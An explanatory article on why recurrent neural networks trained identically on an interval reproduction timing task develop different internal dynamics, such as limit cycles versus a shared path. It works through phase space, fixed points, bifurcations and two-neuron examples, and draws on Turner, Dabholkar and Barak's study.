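# Why recurrent networks trained identically on a timing task can learn different dynamics

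## Recurrent networks, phase space and the interval reproduction task

A recurrent neural network computes its state at each time step from its previous state and the current input. Because the state depends on earlier inputs, such networks suit tasks that unfold in time, and neuroscientists train them as models of brain circuits. Two recurrent networks trained on the same task with the same settings can reach the same low error through different internal dynamics. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, trained 400 small networks to reproduce a time interval and found that most of them fell into a few types. In some networks, the activity would circle indefinitely if an expected signal never came, while in others it follows a single path that ends in a response.

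Sussillo and Barak (2012) pointed out in *Opening the Black Box* that supervised training specifies which function a network should perform but not how. This is why identically trained networks can learn different dynamics. Finding out how a trained network performs its function means treating it as a dynamical system, whose present state determines its next one, and studying how that state changes over time.

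### The state and how it moves

The networks in the interval study follow one update rule:

h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + W_in u(t) + b)

The state h(t) is a list of N numbers, one for the activity of each unit. The matrix W holds the strengths of the connections among the units, W_in holds the strengths of those from the inputs u(t), and b gives each unit a constant offset. The function tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A linear readout computes the output, y(t) = w·h(t) + c, as a weighted sum of the units' activity plus a constant. Turner and colleagues used networks of 20 to 50 units, so W alone contains between 400 and 2,500 adjustable numbers. Every trial began from a state of all zeros.

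Phase space is the space of all possible network states, with one axis per unit. For these networks, each axis runs from −1 to 1. At any moment the network occupies one point in this space, and over a trial the point traces out a trajectory. When there is no input, the next point depends only on the present one, and this input-free motion is called the network's autonomous dynamics. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) extends the idea to any period of constant input. Each period has its own dynamics, which change when the input changes. In a task with brief pulses, the autonomous dynamics apply nearly all the time. A pulse replaces them for a few steps and leaves the network in a new state.

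A single unit that follows h(t) = tanh(w h(t−1)), with no input or offset, shows how the dynamics depend on the weight w. If w is 0.5, activity that starts at 1 falls to 0.46, then 0.23, then 0.11, and continues towards zero. Zero is a fixed point, a state that the dynamics leave unchanged, and it is stable because nearby states move towards it. If w is 2, zero is still a fixed point but is unstable. Any small departure from it grows until the unit settles at about 0.96 or −0.96, which are both stable fixed points. The unit can then store one bit, because it stays near whichever of these two values it was pushed towards. Sussillo and Barak found a similar arrangement in a network of 1,000 units that had learned to store three bits. It had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of the bits. Between them were saddle points, which attract the state along most directions and repel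 it along a few. The state passed close to these saddle points when it moved from one memory to another.

When w is exactly 1, zero is the only fixed point, but a state at 0.1 moves by just 0.0003 in a step and needs about 450 steps to fall to half its value, so it stays above half its value throughout a 200-step trial. Such a state is called a slow point. A network can use it much as it uses a fixed point, or can use its slow movement as a delay. Sussillo and Barak search for both kinds of point by minimising q, half the squared speed of the state, which is zero at a fixed point and small at a slow one.

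With two units, the state can also move in a loop. Suppose the weights rotate the state by 12 degrees at each step and stretch its distance from the centre by a fifth. Near the centre, the stretching outweighs the squashing by tanh, so the state spirals outwards. Further out, the squashing is stronger and pulls the state back in. The state settles on a closed loop in between, called a limit cycle, and keeps circling it about once every thirty steps. The standard example is the Van der Pol oscillator, which *Generative System Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses to illustrate how a system can settle into the same orbit from different starting points.

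If the weights instead shrink the distance by a tenth at each step, the state spirals in to zero and stops there. The spiral is a transient, meaning the motion before the state settles. Transients are easy to overlook because they die out, but a readout that responds when the state passes a certain point on the spiral will still produce a well-timed output.

Somewhere between shrinking and stretching, the fixed point at the centre loses its stability and the loop appears. This is a bifurcation, a qualitative change in the dynamics as the weights vary. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) defines it formally as a change in the number or stability of fixed points, periodic orbits or other sets of states that the dynamics map onto themselves. The single unit also has a bifurcation, at w = 1, where one fixed point becomes three. Bifurcations matter for trained networks because even a small training step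 that crosses one changes what the network would do in the long run. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues, 2025) followed one network through training on a delayed response. The network first solved the problem with a line of slow points. With more training the line curled up, and a limit cycle eventually replaced it.

### Seeing fifty dimensions on a page

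A phase space with fifty axes can't be drawn, so researchers usually plot trajectories on principal components. The first principal component is the direction in phase space along which the recorded activity varies most. Each later component is the direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones, that captures the most remaining variation. Plotting the first two gives a two-dimensional projection of the trajectory, which is fairly accurate if a few directions carry most of the variation.

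A plot of a network's principal components can mislead. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn's finding that signals that merely change smoothly in time can yield oscillating principal components, even when nothing in the system oscillates. A round shape in such a plot therefore only suggests a limit cycle. To confirm it, one has to keep the network running and check whether its state repeats the loop. This is easy with artificial networks, which is one good reason to study them.

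### Training

Training starts from random weights and aims to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the required ones. The standard method, backpropagation through time, follows the update rule through every step of a trial to compute how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the procedure repeats.

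Turner and colleagues used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Their training set held 512 random trials, which they reshuffled before each pass and fed to the network 64 at a time. They stopped when the mean squared error on the training set fell to 0.0001, or after 10,000 passes. The dynamics a network ends up with are a by-product of lowering the loss from one particular random start, because nothing in the procedure specifies fixed points, loops or paths.

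### The task as the network receives it

The interval reproduction task, also known as Ready-Set-Go, comes from a 2010 study of human timing. People saw two brief flashes, Ready and Set, and had to press a key after Set with a delay equal to the interval between the flashes. In the version for networks, pulses on two separate input channels replace the flashes, and an output pulse replaces the key press.

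Each trial lasts 200 steps, and each pulse lasts 5. Ready arrives after a random wait of 10 to 20 steps, Set follows after an interval of 20 to 50 steps, and the Go pulse is due after the same interval again. The table shows a trial in which Ready begins at step 15 and the interval is 30 steps, counted from the start of one pulse to the start of the next.

| Steps | Ready channel | Set channel | Required output |
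|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15–19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20–44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45–49 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50–74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75–79 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 80–200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network has to bridge two silent stretches of 25 steps each. Its inputs don't mark the passing of time during either, so its autonomous dynamics must track time. Up to step 44, this trial is identical to one with the same start and an interval of 50, because Set has not yet arrived in either, so the state must follow the same path in both. When Set arrives, the only record of the elapsed time is how far the state has travelled along that path. The inputs stay silent after the Set pulse, so the state at the end of the pulse already determines when Go will come. The further the state has travelled before Set, the longer it must take to reach Go afterwards.

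### What the loss constrains

The loss is the mean squared difference between the actual output and the last column of the table. This is a strict test on the trained trials. A network that never produced any output would be wrong on 5 steps in 200 and have an error of 0.025, which is 250 times the stopping threshold. A perfectly shaped Go pulse that came one step late would be wrong on two steps, for an error of 0.01 on that trial. If the error averages over all 200 steps, a network that meets the stopping threshold can therefore be a full step off on at most about one trial in a hundred.

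The strict requirement applies only to the output, which is a single number. For the output to be zero, the state must lie on a flat surface in phase space, the set of points where w·h + c = 0. Go requires the state to jump to a parallel surface for five steps. In a network of 20 units, this fixes one direction out of 20 at each moment and does not directly constrain the other 19, so the state can creep, curve or circle within the surface. The timing requirement restricts this movement indirectly, since the states after 20, 21 and up to 50 steps must all be different enough for Set to send them to different places, but a great many paths meet that condition.

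*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) uses a simpler memory task to show how loosely a task can constrain a network's weights. A network without the squashing function receives a pulse of some size and has to output the same number after a delay τ, with no constraint on its output at any other time. The network solves the task if its weights satisfy a single condition, cᵀ e^((−I+W)τ) b = 1, where b stands for the input weights, c for the readout weights and I for the identity matrix. The left-hand side is the factor by which the network multiplies the pulse between input and output. An enormous range of weights satisfies this condition. One solution holds the number steadily in a single direction of phase space, while another passes it along a chain of directions so that it reaches the output only after the delay.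 The paper describes gradient descent as a tiebreaker among solutions that the task itself does not rank, one that favours the single steady direction when the starting weights are small. The interval task is more demanding because its loss depends on the output at every step of the trial, but different solutions can still satisfy it equally well.

Training also leaves a network's behavior outside the training trials unconstrained in two ways. First, no trained interval is longer than 50 steps, so the loss does not constrain what a network does if Set comes after 70 steps or never comes. Running a trained network on such inputs tests how it extrapolates. Second, the loss does not constrain what the network does after the trial ends. Turner and colleagues made their trials long enough to require at least 70 steps of silence after Go, but a network could meet that requirement either by coming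 to rest or by continuing to change state in ways that the readout does not register. In the delayed-response task of Kurtkaya and colleagues, the loss covered only the delay and the response. Networks with slow points and networks with limit cycles produced equivalent results until the trial ended. After that, the networks with slow points settled into steady activity, while those with limit cycles repeated the whole sequence.

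### Identical settings, and what counts as the same solution

Two networks have identical training settings if they share the architecture, the task, the optimiser and the stopping rule, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. The 400 networks of the interval study come in four sizes (20, 30, 40 and 50 units), so this definition applies only to networks of the same size. It includes the stopping rule because, if one network had trained to a much lower error than another, a difference in their dynamics might only mean that one of them had not finished training. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) guard against this in the same way in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, by training all networks on a task to a common error threshold before comparing them. The starting weights alone can make a difference.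 In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks with the same task and loss developed different internal structures depending on their starting weights.

Whether two networks have found the same solution depends on what is compared. All the successful networks produce the same output on the training trials, because that is what counts as success. Practically no two have the same weights, but this is uninteresting because renumbering a network's units changes its weight matrix without changing what the network does, and 20 units can be renumbered in more than two billion billion ways. Huang and colleagues compare networks by their behaviour on inputs outside the training range, their dynamics and their weights, and allow for renumbering when they compare weights. Two networks can be similar by one of these measures and very different by another.

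Turner and colleagues count two solutions as different if they differ qualitatively in their activity on trained trials or in their responses to an extrapolation test. They chose this criterion with animal experiments in mind, where a researcher can record activity and present unfamiliar stimuli but cannot read off the wiring. Under this rule, two limit cycles of slightly different shape are the same type of solution, while a limit cycle and a slow point are different types even if the networks that contain them give the same answer on every training trial.

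## A two-neuron network that solves one task in several ways

Even the smallest networks in the interval study have more than 400 weights, too many to chart which settings solve the task and how those settings relate. Turner and colleagues therefore began with a network of two neurons. Its only parameters are the four weights of the matrix W, and it has no inputs, offsets or separate readout. Its task is to move its state from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in a fixed time, and the loss depends only on the final state. Without the squashing function, the network can be solved by hand, and even then its solutions fall into separate groups.

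### Two steps in a linear network

The linear network multiplies its state by W at every step. If it has two steps to reach the target, the matrix A = W² must turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). Multiplying a matrix by (1, 0) gives its first column, so the first column of A must be (0, 1), while the second can be anything. With a semicolon separating the rows, A = (0, a; 1, d) for any numbers a and d.

A network that could apply A in one step would have a flat plane of solutions, with one point for each choice of a and d, and could move continuously between any two of them without error. The recurrent network has to use the same weights twice, so it needs a square root of A, meaning a matrix W whose square is A. Turner and colleagues therefore distinguish the continuous choice of A from the discrete choice among its square roots, which is like the choice between 2 and −2 as a square root of 4.

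How many roots A has depends on its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. A matrix that rotates every direction has complex eigenvalues instead. For A, the eigenvalues are the solutions of λ² − dλ − a = 0. Higham (1987), in *Computing real square roots of a real matrix*, gave conditions for a real matrix to have a real square root, and Turner and colleagues apply them to this family. Leaving aside borderline cases, there are three possibilities:

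| Eigenvalues of A | When this happens | Real square roots |
|---|---|---|
| A complex pair | d² + 4a < 0 | 2 |
| Two different positive numbers | d² + 4a > 0, a < 0, d > 0 | 4 |
| At least one negative number | all other cases | 0 |

The last row holds because W would have to stretch each eigenvector of A by a real factor whose square is that eigenvector's eigenvalue, and no real number has a negative square. Turner and colleagues trained linear networks from random weights between −3 and 3, and the resulting A matrices fell in the regions that have real roots. Single-step networks, trained for comparison, spread over the plane.

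The matrix for a quarter turn anticlockwise, A = (0, −1; 1, 0), has complex eigenvalues. Its two roots are W = (1/√2)(1, −1; 1, 1) and the negative of that matrix. The positive root turns the state by 45 degrees at each step, so the state passes through (0.71, 0.71) on its way to the target, (0, 1). The negative root turns it by 225 degrees at each step, so it passes through (−0.71, −0.71) instead. Two of these steps total 450 degrees, a full turn plus a quarter turn, so the state still lands exactly on the target.

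For real eigenvalues, take A = (0, −4; 1, 5), whose eigenvalues are 1 and 4. The starting state is the sum of two eigenvectors, (4/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 1/3). Over the two steps, the network must leave (4/3, −1/3) as it is and multiply (−1/3, 1/3) by 4. It can do the latter by doubling that part twice, or by multiplying it by −2 twice:

- Doubling gives W = (2/3, −4/3; 1/3, 7/3), with the midpoint (2/3, 1/3).
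- Multiplying by −2 gives W = (2, 4; −1, −3), with the midpoint (2, −1).

The other two roots are the negatives of these matrices. They also flip the sign of (4/3, −1/3) at each step, and their midpoints are (−2/3, −1/3) and (−2, 1). All four networks share A, so they have the same state after every even number of steps. They differ only on the odd steps, which don't count toward the loss.

The number of roots can grow with the number of steps. A network that has to make a quarter turn in ten steps can rotate by 9, 45 or 81 degrees per step, or by any of seven larger angles, because extra full turns don't change where it ends up.

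### Which solutions connect

Counting the roots of one A does not settle how many separate groups of solutions there are, because two roots of the same A might connect through solutions with a different A. The midpoint gives a way to check. Call it (p, r). It is also the first column of W, since W sends (1, 0) there. Requiring the next step to land on (0, 1) then fixes the other two weights:

W = (p, −p²/r; r, 1/r − p)

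Each midpoint with nonzero r gives exactly one solution, and midpoints with r = 0 give none. The solutions therefore form two separate sheets, one with positive r and one with negative r.

The weight r connects the first neuron to the second. If r is zero, the second neuron receives no input and stays at its starting value of zero. The state after two steps is then (p², 0), and the loss, which is the squared distance from the target, is at least 1. Any gradual change of weights from one sheet to the other has to cross this barrier at r = 0.

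In the example with real eigenvalues, two of the four roots lie on each sheet. The midpoints (2/3, 1/3) and (−2, 1) both have positive r, so moving the midpoint along the straight line between them gradually changes one root into the other without any error. A quarter of the way along, at (0, 1/2), the weights are (0, 0; 1/2, 2) and the matrix A has a zero eigenvalue, a case that the count by Turner and colleagues leaves out. One A can therefore have four roots even though there are only two separate sheets.

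A single sheet can also contain very different dynamics. Keep r at 1 and vary p:

| p | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.25, 0) | spirals in to zero |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) | repeats every 6 steps |
| 1.5 | (1.5, 1) | (0, 1) | (−2.25, −2) | spirals outwards without limit |

The loss is zero in every row and at every value of p in between, yet there is a bifurcation at p = 1. The repeating path at p = 1 attracts no other states, so it is not a limit cycle. A network started twice as far out would follow a loop twice as large. A limit cycle needs a nonlinear function to fix the size of the loop.

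### Ten thousand tanh networks

In the main two-neuron experiment, the state changes continuously in time, according to

dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x)

The −x term makes activity leak away, and W tanh(x) is the input the neurons give each other and themselves. The state starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) at time 10. The leak alone would shrink it to less than a twenty-thousandth of its starting size by then, so the weights have to sustain activity as well as redirect it. The loss is half the squared distance from the target. Turner and colleagues drew the four weights at random between −1.5 and 1.5 and trained 10,000 such networks with Adam.

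Turner and colleagues chose three representative solutions. One network has a stable fixed point near the target, so its state arrives and stays there. Another has a limit cycle that passes near the target, and its state is at the right place on the loop at time 10 but then keeps going round. In the third, the activity grows, passes through the target and gradually decays to zero, which they call transient amplification. Such solutions are uncommon with tanh because few of the trained networks have a stable fixed point at zero. The paper does not give the number of networks of each type.

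A network can have a fixed point at the target and still not reach it. For (0, 1) to be a fixed point, the second neuron must not influence the first, and the second neuron's weight onto itself must be 1/tanh(1), or about 1.31. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), (0, −1) is then a fixed point too. If the first neuron pushes the second downwards at the start, the state moves towards (0, −1) instead. In practice, the fixed point only has to be near the target, because the state may still be moving at time 10.

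Much of the difference between these types is explained by their behaviour near zero, where tanh(x) is almost equal to x and the equation is approximately dx/dt = (W − I)x, where I is the identity matrix. Activity near zero dies out if both eigenvalues of W have a real part below 1. When a single real eigenvalue passes 1, two new fixed points appear, and when the real part of a complex pair passes 1, a limit cycle appears, as in the earlier examples with one and two units. The weights where these changes happen form boundaries between types of dynamics, which Turner and colleagues could draw on a map of the solutions.

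To make the map, they took the plane through their three chosen solutions in the four-dimensional space of weights and computed the loss at each point. This plane accounts for 94% of the variance among all the solutions, close to the 95% captured by the best possible plane, which the first two principal components define. Some solutions lie along a continuous band of low loss, and others sit on isolated islands. The band crosses one of the boundaries, so two networks can have different types of dynamics even though a path of low loss connects them.

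Two islands that look separate on this plane might connect outside it, just as a slice through a ring can show two separate discs. But at least one barrier is real, for the same reason as in the linear network. If the weight from the first neuron to the second is zero, the second neuron stays at zero and the loss is at least 1/2. Solutions exist on both sides of this barrier, because the state can circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) by a quarter turn in one direction or three quarters of a turn in the other. At the start, the first neuron has to push the second upwards for the quarter turn and downwards for the three-quarter turn.

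Turner and colleagues contrast this with an epidemic model from earlier work on underspecification, in which many parameter settings also fit the same data. The model's solutions all lie on one connected surface with no bifurcations. They also point to a study of two-unit gated networks that found several types of dynamics by varying the statistics of the inputs. Varying the inputs changes the loss, whereas Turner and colleagues trained all 10,000 of their tanh networks on the same loss.

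### How the starting weights determine the outcome

Training is itself a dynamical system whose state is the set of weights. It lowers the loss step by step, taking each set of starting weights to some solution. The starting weights that lead to a given solution, or connected group of solutions, make up its basin of attraction.

The basins of the linear network are easy to work out if W can only be a rotation, because training then adjusts a single angle θ. The loss after two steps is 2 − 2 sin 2θ, which is zero at 45 and 225 degrees and has its maximum of 4 at 135 and 315 degrees. Gradient descent with small steps takes every starting angle between −45 and 135 degrees to 45, and every starting angle between 135 and 315 degrees to 225. Two networks that start at 134 and 136 degrees are almost identical, but training leaves them half a turn apart.

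When all four weights are free, the starting weights determine both which separate group of solutions a run reaches and where in that group it stops. A small difference in starting weights can therefore change the type of dynamics, either because the two starts lie in different basins or because the runs stop on opposite sides of a bifurcation. The 10,000 runs differ only in their random starting weights. The task has only one trial, so the order of the data cannot vary.

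A network's starting weights can determine which solution it learns even when the solutions are not isolated. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) analyses a feedforward network, one without recurrent connections, that has a whole family of zero-error solutions. When it is trained without noise, the starting weights alone determine which of these solutions it reaches, and the paper predicts which one by finding the solution closest to those weights. Other starting weights drawn from the same distribution lead to other solutions in the family.

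Because of the barrier, a tanh network whose loss has fallen below 1/2 can't reverse the sign of the connection from its first neuron to its second unless its loss rises again. Before the loss falls that low, the sign may still change, so the initial sign doesn't determine the final one. In the rotation example, a network that starts at −30 degrees has a negative connection and a loss of 3.7, and training takes it to 45 degrees, where the connection is positive.

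### Replacing tanh with ReLU

The available solutions also depend on the function each neuron applies. Turner and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. None of the ReLU networks developed a limit cycle. Some had non-zero fixed points, as with tanh, while in others the activity grew strongly before decaying to zero. In still others, the state passed through the target and then diverged, which did not happen with tanh.

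The ReLU networks have no limit cycles because of how ReLU scales. Doubling a neuron's input doubles its output, and these networks have no offsets, so doubling the starting state doubles the whole trajectory. If one trajectory is a closed loop, there is another loop twice the size, and one for every size in between, so no single loop can draw in the states around it. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) checks the activation functions in a standard software library and finds this scaling property only in ReLU, its variant leaky ReLU and the identity function. It also proves that, on each side of zero, any function with this property is either zero everywhere or unbounded. Activity in a ReLU network can therefore keep growing, whereas in a tanh network the leak eventually balances the output of tanh, which never exceeds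 1.

A simple set of ReLU networks, worked out here as an illustration, shows all three long-run outcomes. In each network, the first neuron receives no connections, so its activity just decays. The second neuron receives connections from the first and from itself.

| Weight from first to second | Second neuron's weight onto itself | Second neuron at time 10 | At time 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
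| 2.45 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.37 | decays to zero |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | stays at 1 |
| 0.405 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 2.72 | grows without limit |

By time 10 the first neuron has decayed to 0.00005, so all three networks are practically on target. In the top row the second neuron reaches about 1.9 before falling back, a clear example of transient amplification. The middle row needs a self-connection of exactly 1, which makes every positive level of activity in the second neuron a fixed point. This again follows from scaling, because a ReLU network without offsets can't have an isolated non-zero fixed point, only a whole line of them running out from zero. Unlike the tanh fixed points, these do not correct an error in the level of activity.

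### What may change in larger networks

The map does not extend to larger networks. It worked because the network had only four weights and nearly all the variation among solutions lay in one plane. Turner and colleagues give this as the reason for using a different, graph-based method to sort the solutions of their timing networks. Studying the dynamics near zero is also less informative for those networks, because they have offsets and zero is generally not a fixed point.

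More neurons also make new solutions possible. Qian and Pehlevan add up a solution's squared activity over time on their linear memory task, and prove that for a delay τ and N neurons this total can't be lower than about τ/N. Getting close to that limit requires activity to surge just as the output is due, for instance by passing along a chain of many neurons. A network of 50 neurons can time this surge much more sharply than a network of two. However, training may not find such solutions, because gradient descent is biased towards steady activity.

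The barriers may also disappear. In the two-neuron network, the first neuron can influence the second only through one weight, so the loss rises if that weight passes through zero. With a third neuron, the first could also influence the second indirectly. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves a general result of this kind for feedforward networks. It starts with a network just large enough to reach zero loss. The only solutions are isolated points that differ in how the neurons are numbered, and adding one neuron to each layer connects them all. Because these solutions are renumbered copies of one another, the theorem does not show that solutions using different algorithms are connected in recurrent networks.

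More direct evidence comes from Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*. They trained 64-unit tanh networks on Sussillo and Barak's three-bit task, again obtaining eight stable fixed points, and then looked for ways to change the weights without changing the output. Their method finds flat directions in weight space, along which the output barely changes, takes a small step along one, corrects any error with a few steps of gradient descent, and repeats. By their loosest criterion for these networks' walks, about 96% of the 4,611 directions were nearly flat. On one walk in a random flat direction, the eight fixed points disappeared. The network's state instead kept drifting within eight separate regions, mostly in directions that do not affect the readout, and the network still performed the task with over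 99.9% accuracy.

So in a larger network, a path of low loss can connect solutions that work in different ways. But the loss along these walks could rise to 0.01, which is 200 times the level at which the original training stopped, and a stricter limit might have blocked some of the paths. Each walk also stayed closer in weight space to its own starting network than to any other trained network, so these experiments don't show whether low-loss paths connect independently trained networks.

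The starting weights can still matter even when the solutions form a connected set. Huang and colleagues deliberately steered walks towards unusual solutions, then trained the networks at the ends of those walks for another 8,000 steps of plain gradient descent. The networks settled nearby and kept their altered dynamics rather than returning to the solution that ordinary training had found.

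## Two ways of reproducing an interval

Turner and colleagues reasoned that a task harder than the two-neuron one might have more solutions, because several algorithms may solve a complex task, or fewer, because the added constraints might leave only one. To find out, they trained 400 networks on each of three tasks from neuroscience. For interval reproduction, they describe two example networks in detail. One times the first interval by moving around a loop and the second by moving elsewhere in phase space. The other times both intervals by moving along the same path.

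### The experiment

The main networks are "vanilla" recurrent networks, which follow the plain tanh update rule and have no gates. Turner and colleagues also tried GRU and LSTM networks on this task, which use gates to control what they retain. The main networks trained on 512 trials, in batches of 64, for at most 10,000 passes. During training, Adam's learning rate, which scales each weight change, fell from 0.001 to 0.00001.

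Each pass consists of eight batches, so a network receives at most 80,000 weight updates. There are 31 whole-step intervals between 20 and 50, and each appears in 16 or 17 of the 512 trials on average. The training set therefore contains many examples across this range and none outside it. The paper does not report how many networks reached the error threshold within 10,000 passes, but it treats their outputs on the trained trials as identical.

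The networks come in four sizes, and the paper does not give the sizes of its two examples. Size can't explain all the variety, though, because the 400 networks fall into more than four solution types. At least one size must therefore include networks of different types.

Machine-learning researchers usually treat differences between random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, as noise to report with error bars. Turner and colleagues marked error bars as not applicable on the conference's checklist because the effect of the seed was part of what they were studying. Later work has also varied the architecture, the learning rule and other settings. Qian and Pehlevan count the interval study among a growing number of attempts to map the solutions that recurrent networks can find.

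### Time as a position on a path

A network can track the time between pulses if its state follows the same trajectory through phase space on every trial, because the state's position along the trajectory then indicates how much time has passed. *Temporal scaling and computing time in neural circuits* (De Corte, Akdoğan and Balsam, 2022) describes models of the brain called population clocks that work this way. Each neuron's activity can rise and fall erratically, as long as it does so in the same way each time. The combined pattern across all the neurons then differs from moment to moment and indicates the elapsed time.

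This works only if the trajectory never revisits a state. *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* (Stine and Jazayeri, 2025) calls such a trajectory untangled.

To time one fixed interval, a network only needs a readout that responds when its state reaches a particular position. Interval reproduction is harder because the interval changes from trial to trial, so Set has to convert elapsed time into remaining time. If the state has travelled for 30 steps, Set has to move it to a point 30 steps from Go. The random wait before Ready must also not affect the timing. One simple way to ensure this is for the state to settle at a fixed point before Ready arrives.

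Set therefore has to reverse the order of the states, so that the one furthest along the path ends up furthest from Go. A network without the tanh function could not do this, because the Set pulse would displace every state by the same amount. A state that was ahead of another before Set would still be ahead afterwards and would reach Go sooner, when it should reach it later. With tanh, the effect of a pulse depends on the current state, because a unit already close to 1 or −1 barely responds to a further push in the same direction.

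Animals may also produce different delays by changing the speed of their neural activity. Stine and Jazayeri describe an experiment in which a coloured cue told monkeys whether to wait 800 or 1,500 milliseconds before responding. Activity in part of the frontal cortex followed similar trajectories in both cases but moved more slowly for the longer wait. A steady input from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, differed between the two waits and appears to control the speed.

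The networks in the interval study have no such input, so their state can move at only one speed at any given point in phase space. To produce different delays, Set must therefore either put the state at different points on one path or send it along different paths.

### A network that uses a loop

In one of the two example networks, the loop network, Ready sends the state onto a nearly circular path. Suppose a full circuit takes 60 steps, so the state moves 6 degrees per step. After 20 steps it has moved 120 degrees, and after 50 steps, 300 degrees. This angle, called the state's phase, tracks elapsed time like the hand of a stopwatch.

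Set then moves the state to a different region of phase space. Where the state lands depends on its phase when Set arrives. A state at 120 degrees has to land 20 steps away from Go, and one at 300 degrees has to land 50 steps away. In Turner and colleagues' plot of the activity on its first two principal components, the trajectory before Set is clearly separate from the trajectory after it.

The loop and the region the state enters after Set are separate, so the state's location indicates both whether Set has arrived and how much time has passed. The output can stay at zero while the state is on the loop, and the region after Set leads to Go.

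On a perfect loop, a circuit must take more than 30 steps, the difference between the longest and shortest trained intervals. If a circuit took 25 steps, the state would be in the same place after 20 steps as after 45. Set would then send it to the same destination in both cases, and Go would come after the same delay. A shorter circuit could work only if the state were still spiralling towards the loop, so that it followed a slightly different path each time round.

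### A network that uses one path twice

In the other example, the shared-path network, the state follows the same path before and after Set. Turner and colleagues describe this network as starting a countdown when Ready arrives, from 50 steps, the longest trained interval. Set then moves the state to an earlier point on the path, and the countdown resumes from there.

An idealised version shows exactly what Set has to do. Ignore the length of the pulses, and number the positions on the path so that Ready puts the state at 0, the state advances by one position per step, and Go begins at 50. If Set arrives after t steps, the state is at position t. Go has to follow t steps later, so Set must move the state to position 50 − t:

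| Interval | Position when Set arrives | Position after Set | Movement caused by Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 20 | 30 | 10 forward |
| 25 steps | 25 | 25 | none |
| 30 steps | 30 | 20 | 10 back |
| 40 steps | 40 | 10 | 30 back |
| 50 steps | 50 | 0 | 50 back |

The Set cue reflects the state about the midpoint of the path. This moves the state backward if the interval is longer than 25 steps and forward if it is shorter, so the description of a jump to an earlier point fits only the longer intervals.

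A different path length would not remove the forward jumps. If Go were at position 60, Set would have to move the state to 60 − t, which is a forward jump for every interval t under 30 steps. If Go were at position 40, the network would respond too soon on intervals longer than 40 steps, because the state would reach Go before Set arrived. The path must therefore be at least 50 steps long, and Set must move the state forward for at least the shortest trained intervals.

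A real network won't jump so neatly from one point on the path to another. The Set pulse lasts five steps, during which the state can leave the path. In the plot, the trajectories after Set converge with the earlier one. Time spent away from the path counts towards the delay. For example, if the state takes five steps to rejoin, it has to rejoin at position 55 − t instead of 50 − t.

Because the path is shared, the idealised network can't wait for Set, although this never shows in the trained trials. A Set pulse after 30 steps puts the state at position 20, exactly where it was 20 steps after Ready. Nothing in the state records whether Set has arrived, so without further input the network must produce Go 30 steps later in both cases.

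For the same reason, a second Set pulse would act just like the first. If it came 10 steps later, the state would be at position 30 again, and the pulse would send it back to 20, delaying Go by 10 steps.

### Late, missing and extra Set pulses

On the trained trials, the two clocks produce the same output. They should differ if Set comes late or not at all. The table compares an idealised loop with a 60-step circuit to an idealised shared path of 50 steps:

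| When Set arrives | Loop | Shared path |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps after Ready | Go 30 steps after Set | Go 30 steps after Set |
| 90 steps after Ready | Go 30 steps after Set | Go 50 steps after Ready, before Set |
| 100 steps after Ready | Go 40 steps after Set | Go 50 steps after Ready, before Set |
| Never | no Go | Go 50 steps after Ready |

After 90 steps, the state has gone around the loop one and a half times, so it is where it was after 30. Set therefore has the same effect as it did then, and the network reproduces 30 steps instead of 90. For an interval of 70 steps, the state would be where it was after 10. Set never arrives that early in training, so training does not directly determine where Set would send the state.

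The "no Go" entry in the last row also depends on a circuit of the loop taking 50 steps or fewer, because during training the output had to be zero for up to 50 steps after Ready. If a circuit takes 60 steps, training never tested the last 10, and the output could in principle become non-zero there.

Turner and colleagues ran their trained networks on intervals longer than any in the training set. They plotted the results with one row per interval and time since Ready running from left to right. A correct Go comes at twice the interval after Ready, so in the trained range the Go pulses form a slanted line. A Go that comes at a fixed time after Ready, regardless of Set, forms a vertical line.

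The results confirmed the main difference between the two clocks. In the loop network, the nearly circular path was part of a limit cycle, so when Set arrives late, the state is at a phase it has already passed through. The plot for the shared-path network showed a vertical line of Go pulses that came before Set.

Turner and colleagues also found that a Set pulse delivered after Go could produce a second output. The loop network, too, could respond to another Set after it had produced Go. The training trials contained no Set pulses after Go, and principal-component plots of activity on those trials did not reveal these responses.

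Turner and colleagues let the loop network run without further input until its state began to repeat. This ruled out the possibility that its nearly circular path was the start of a spiral into a fixed point. If it had been, Go would always follow a sufficiently late Set after the same delay.

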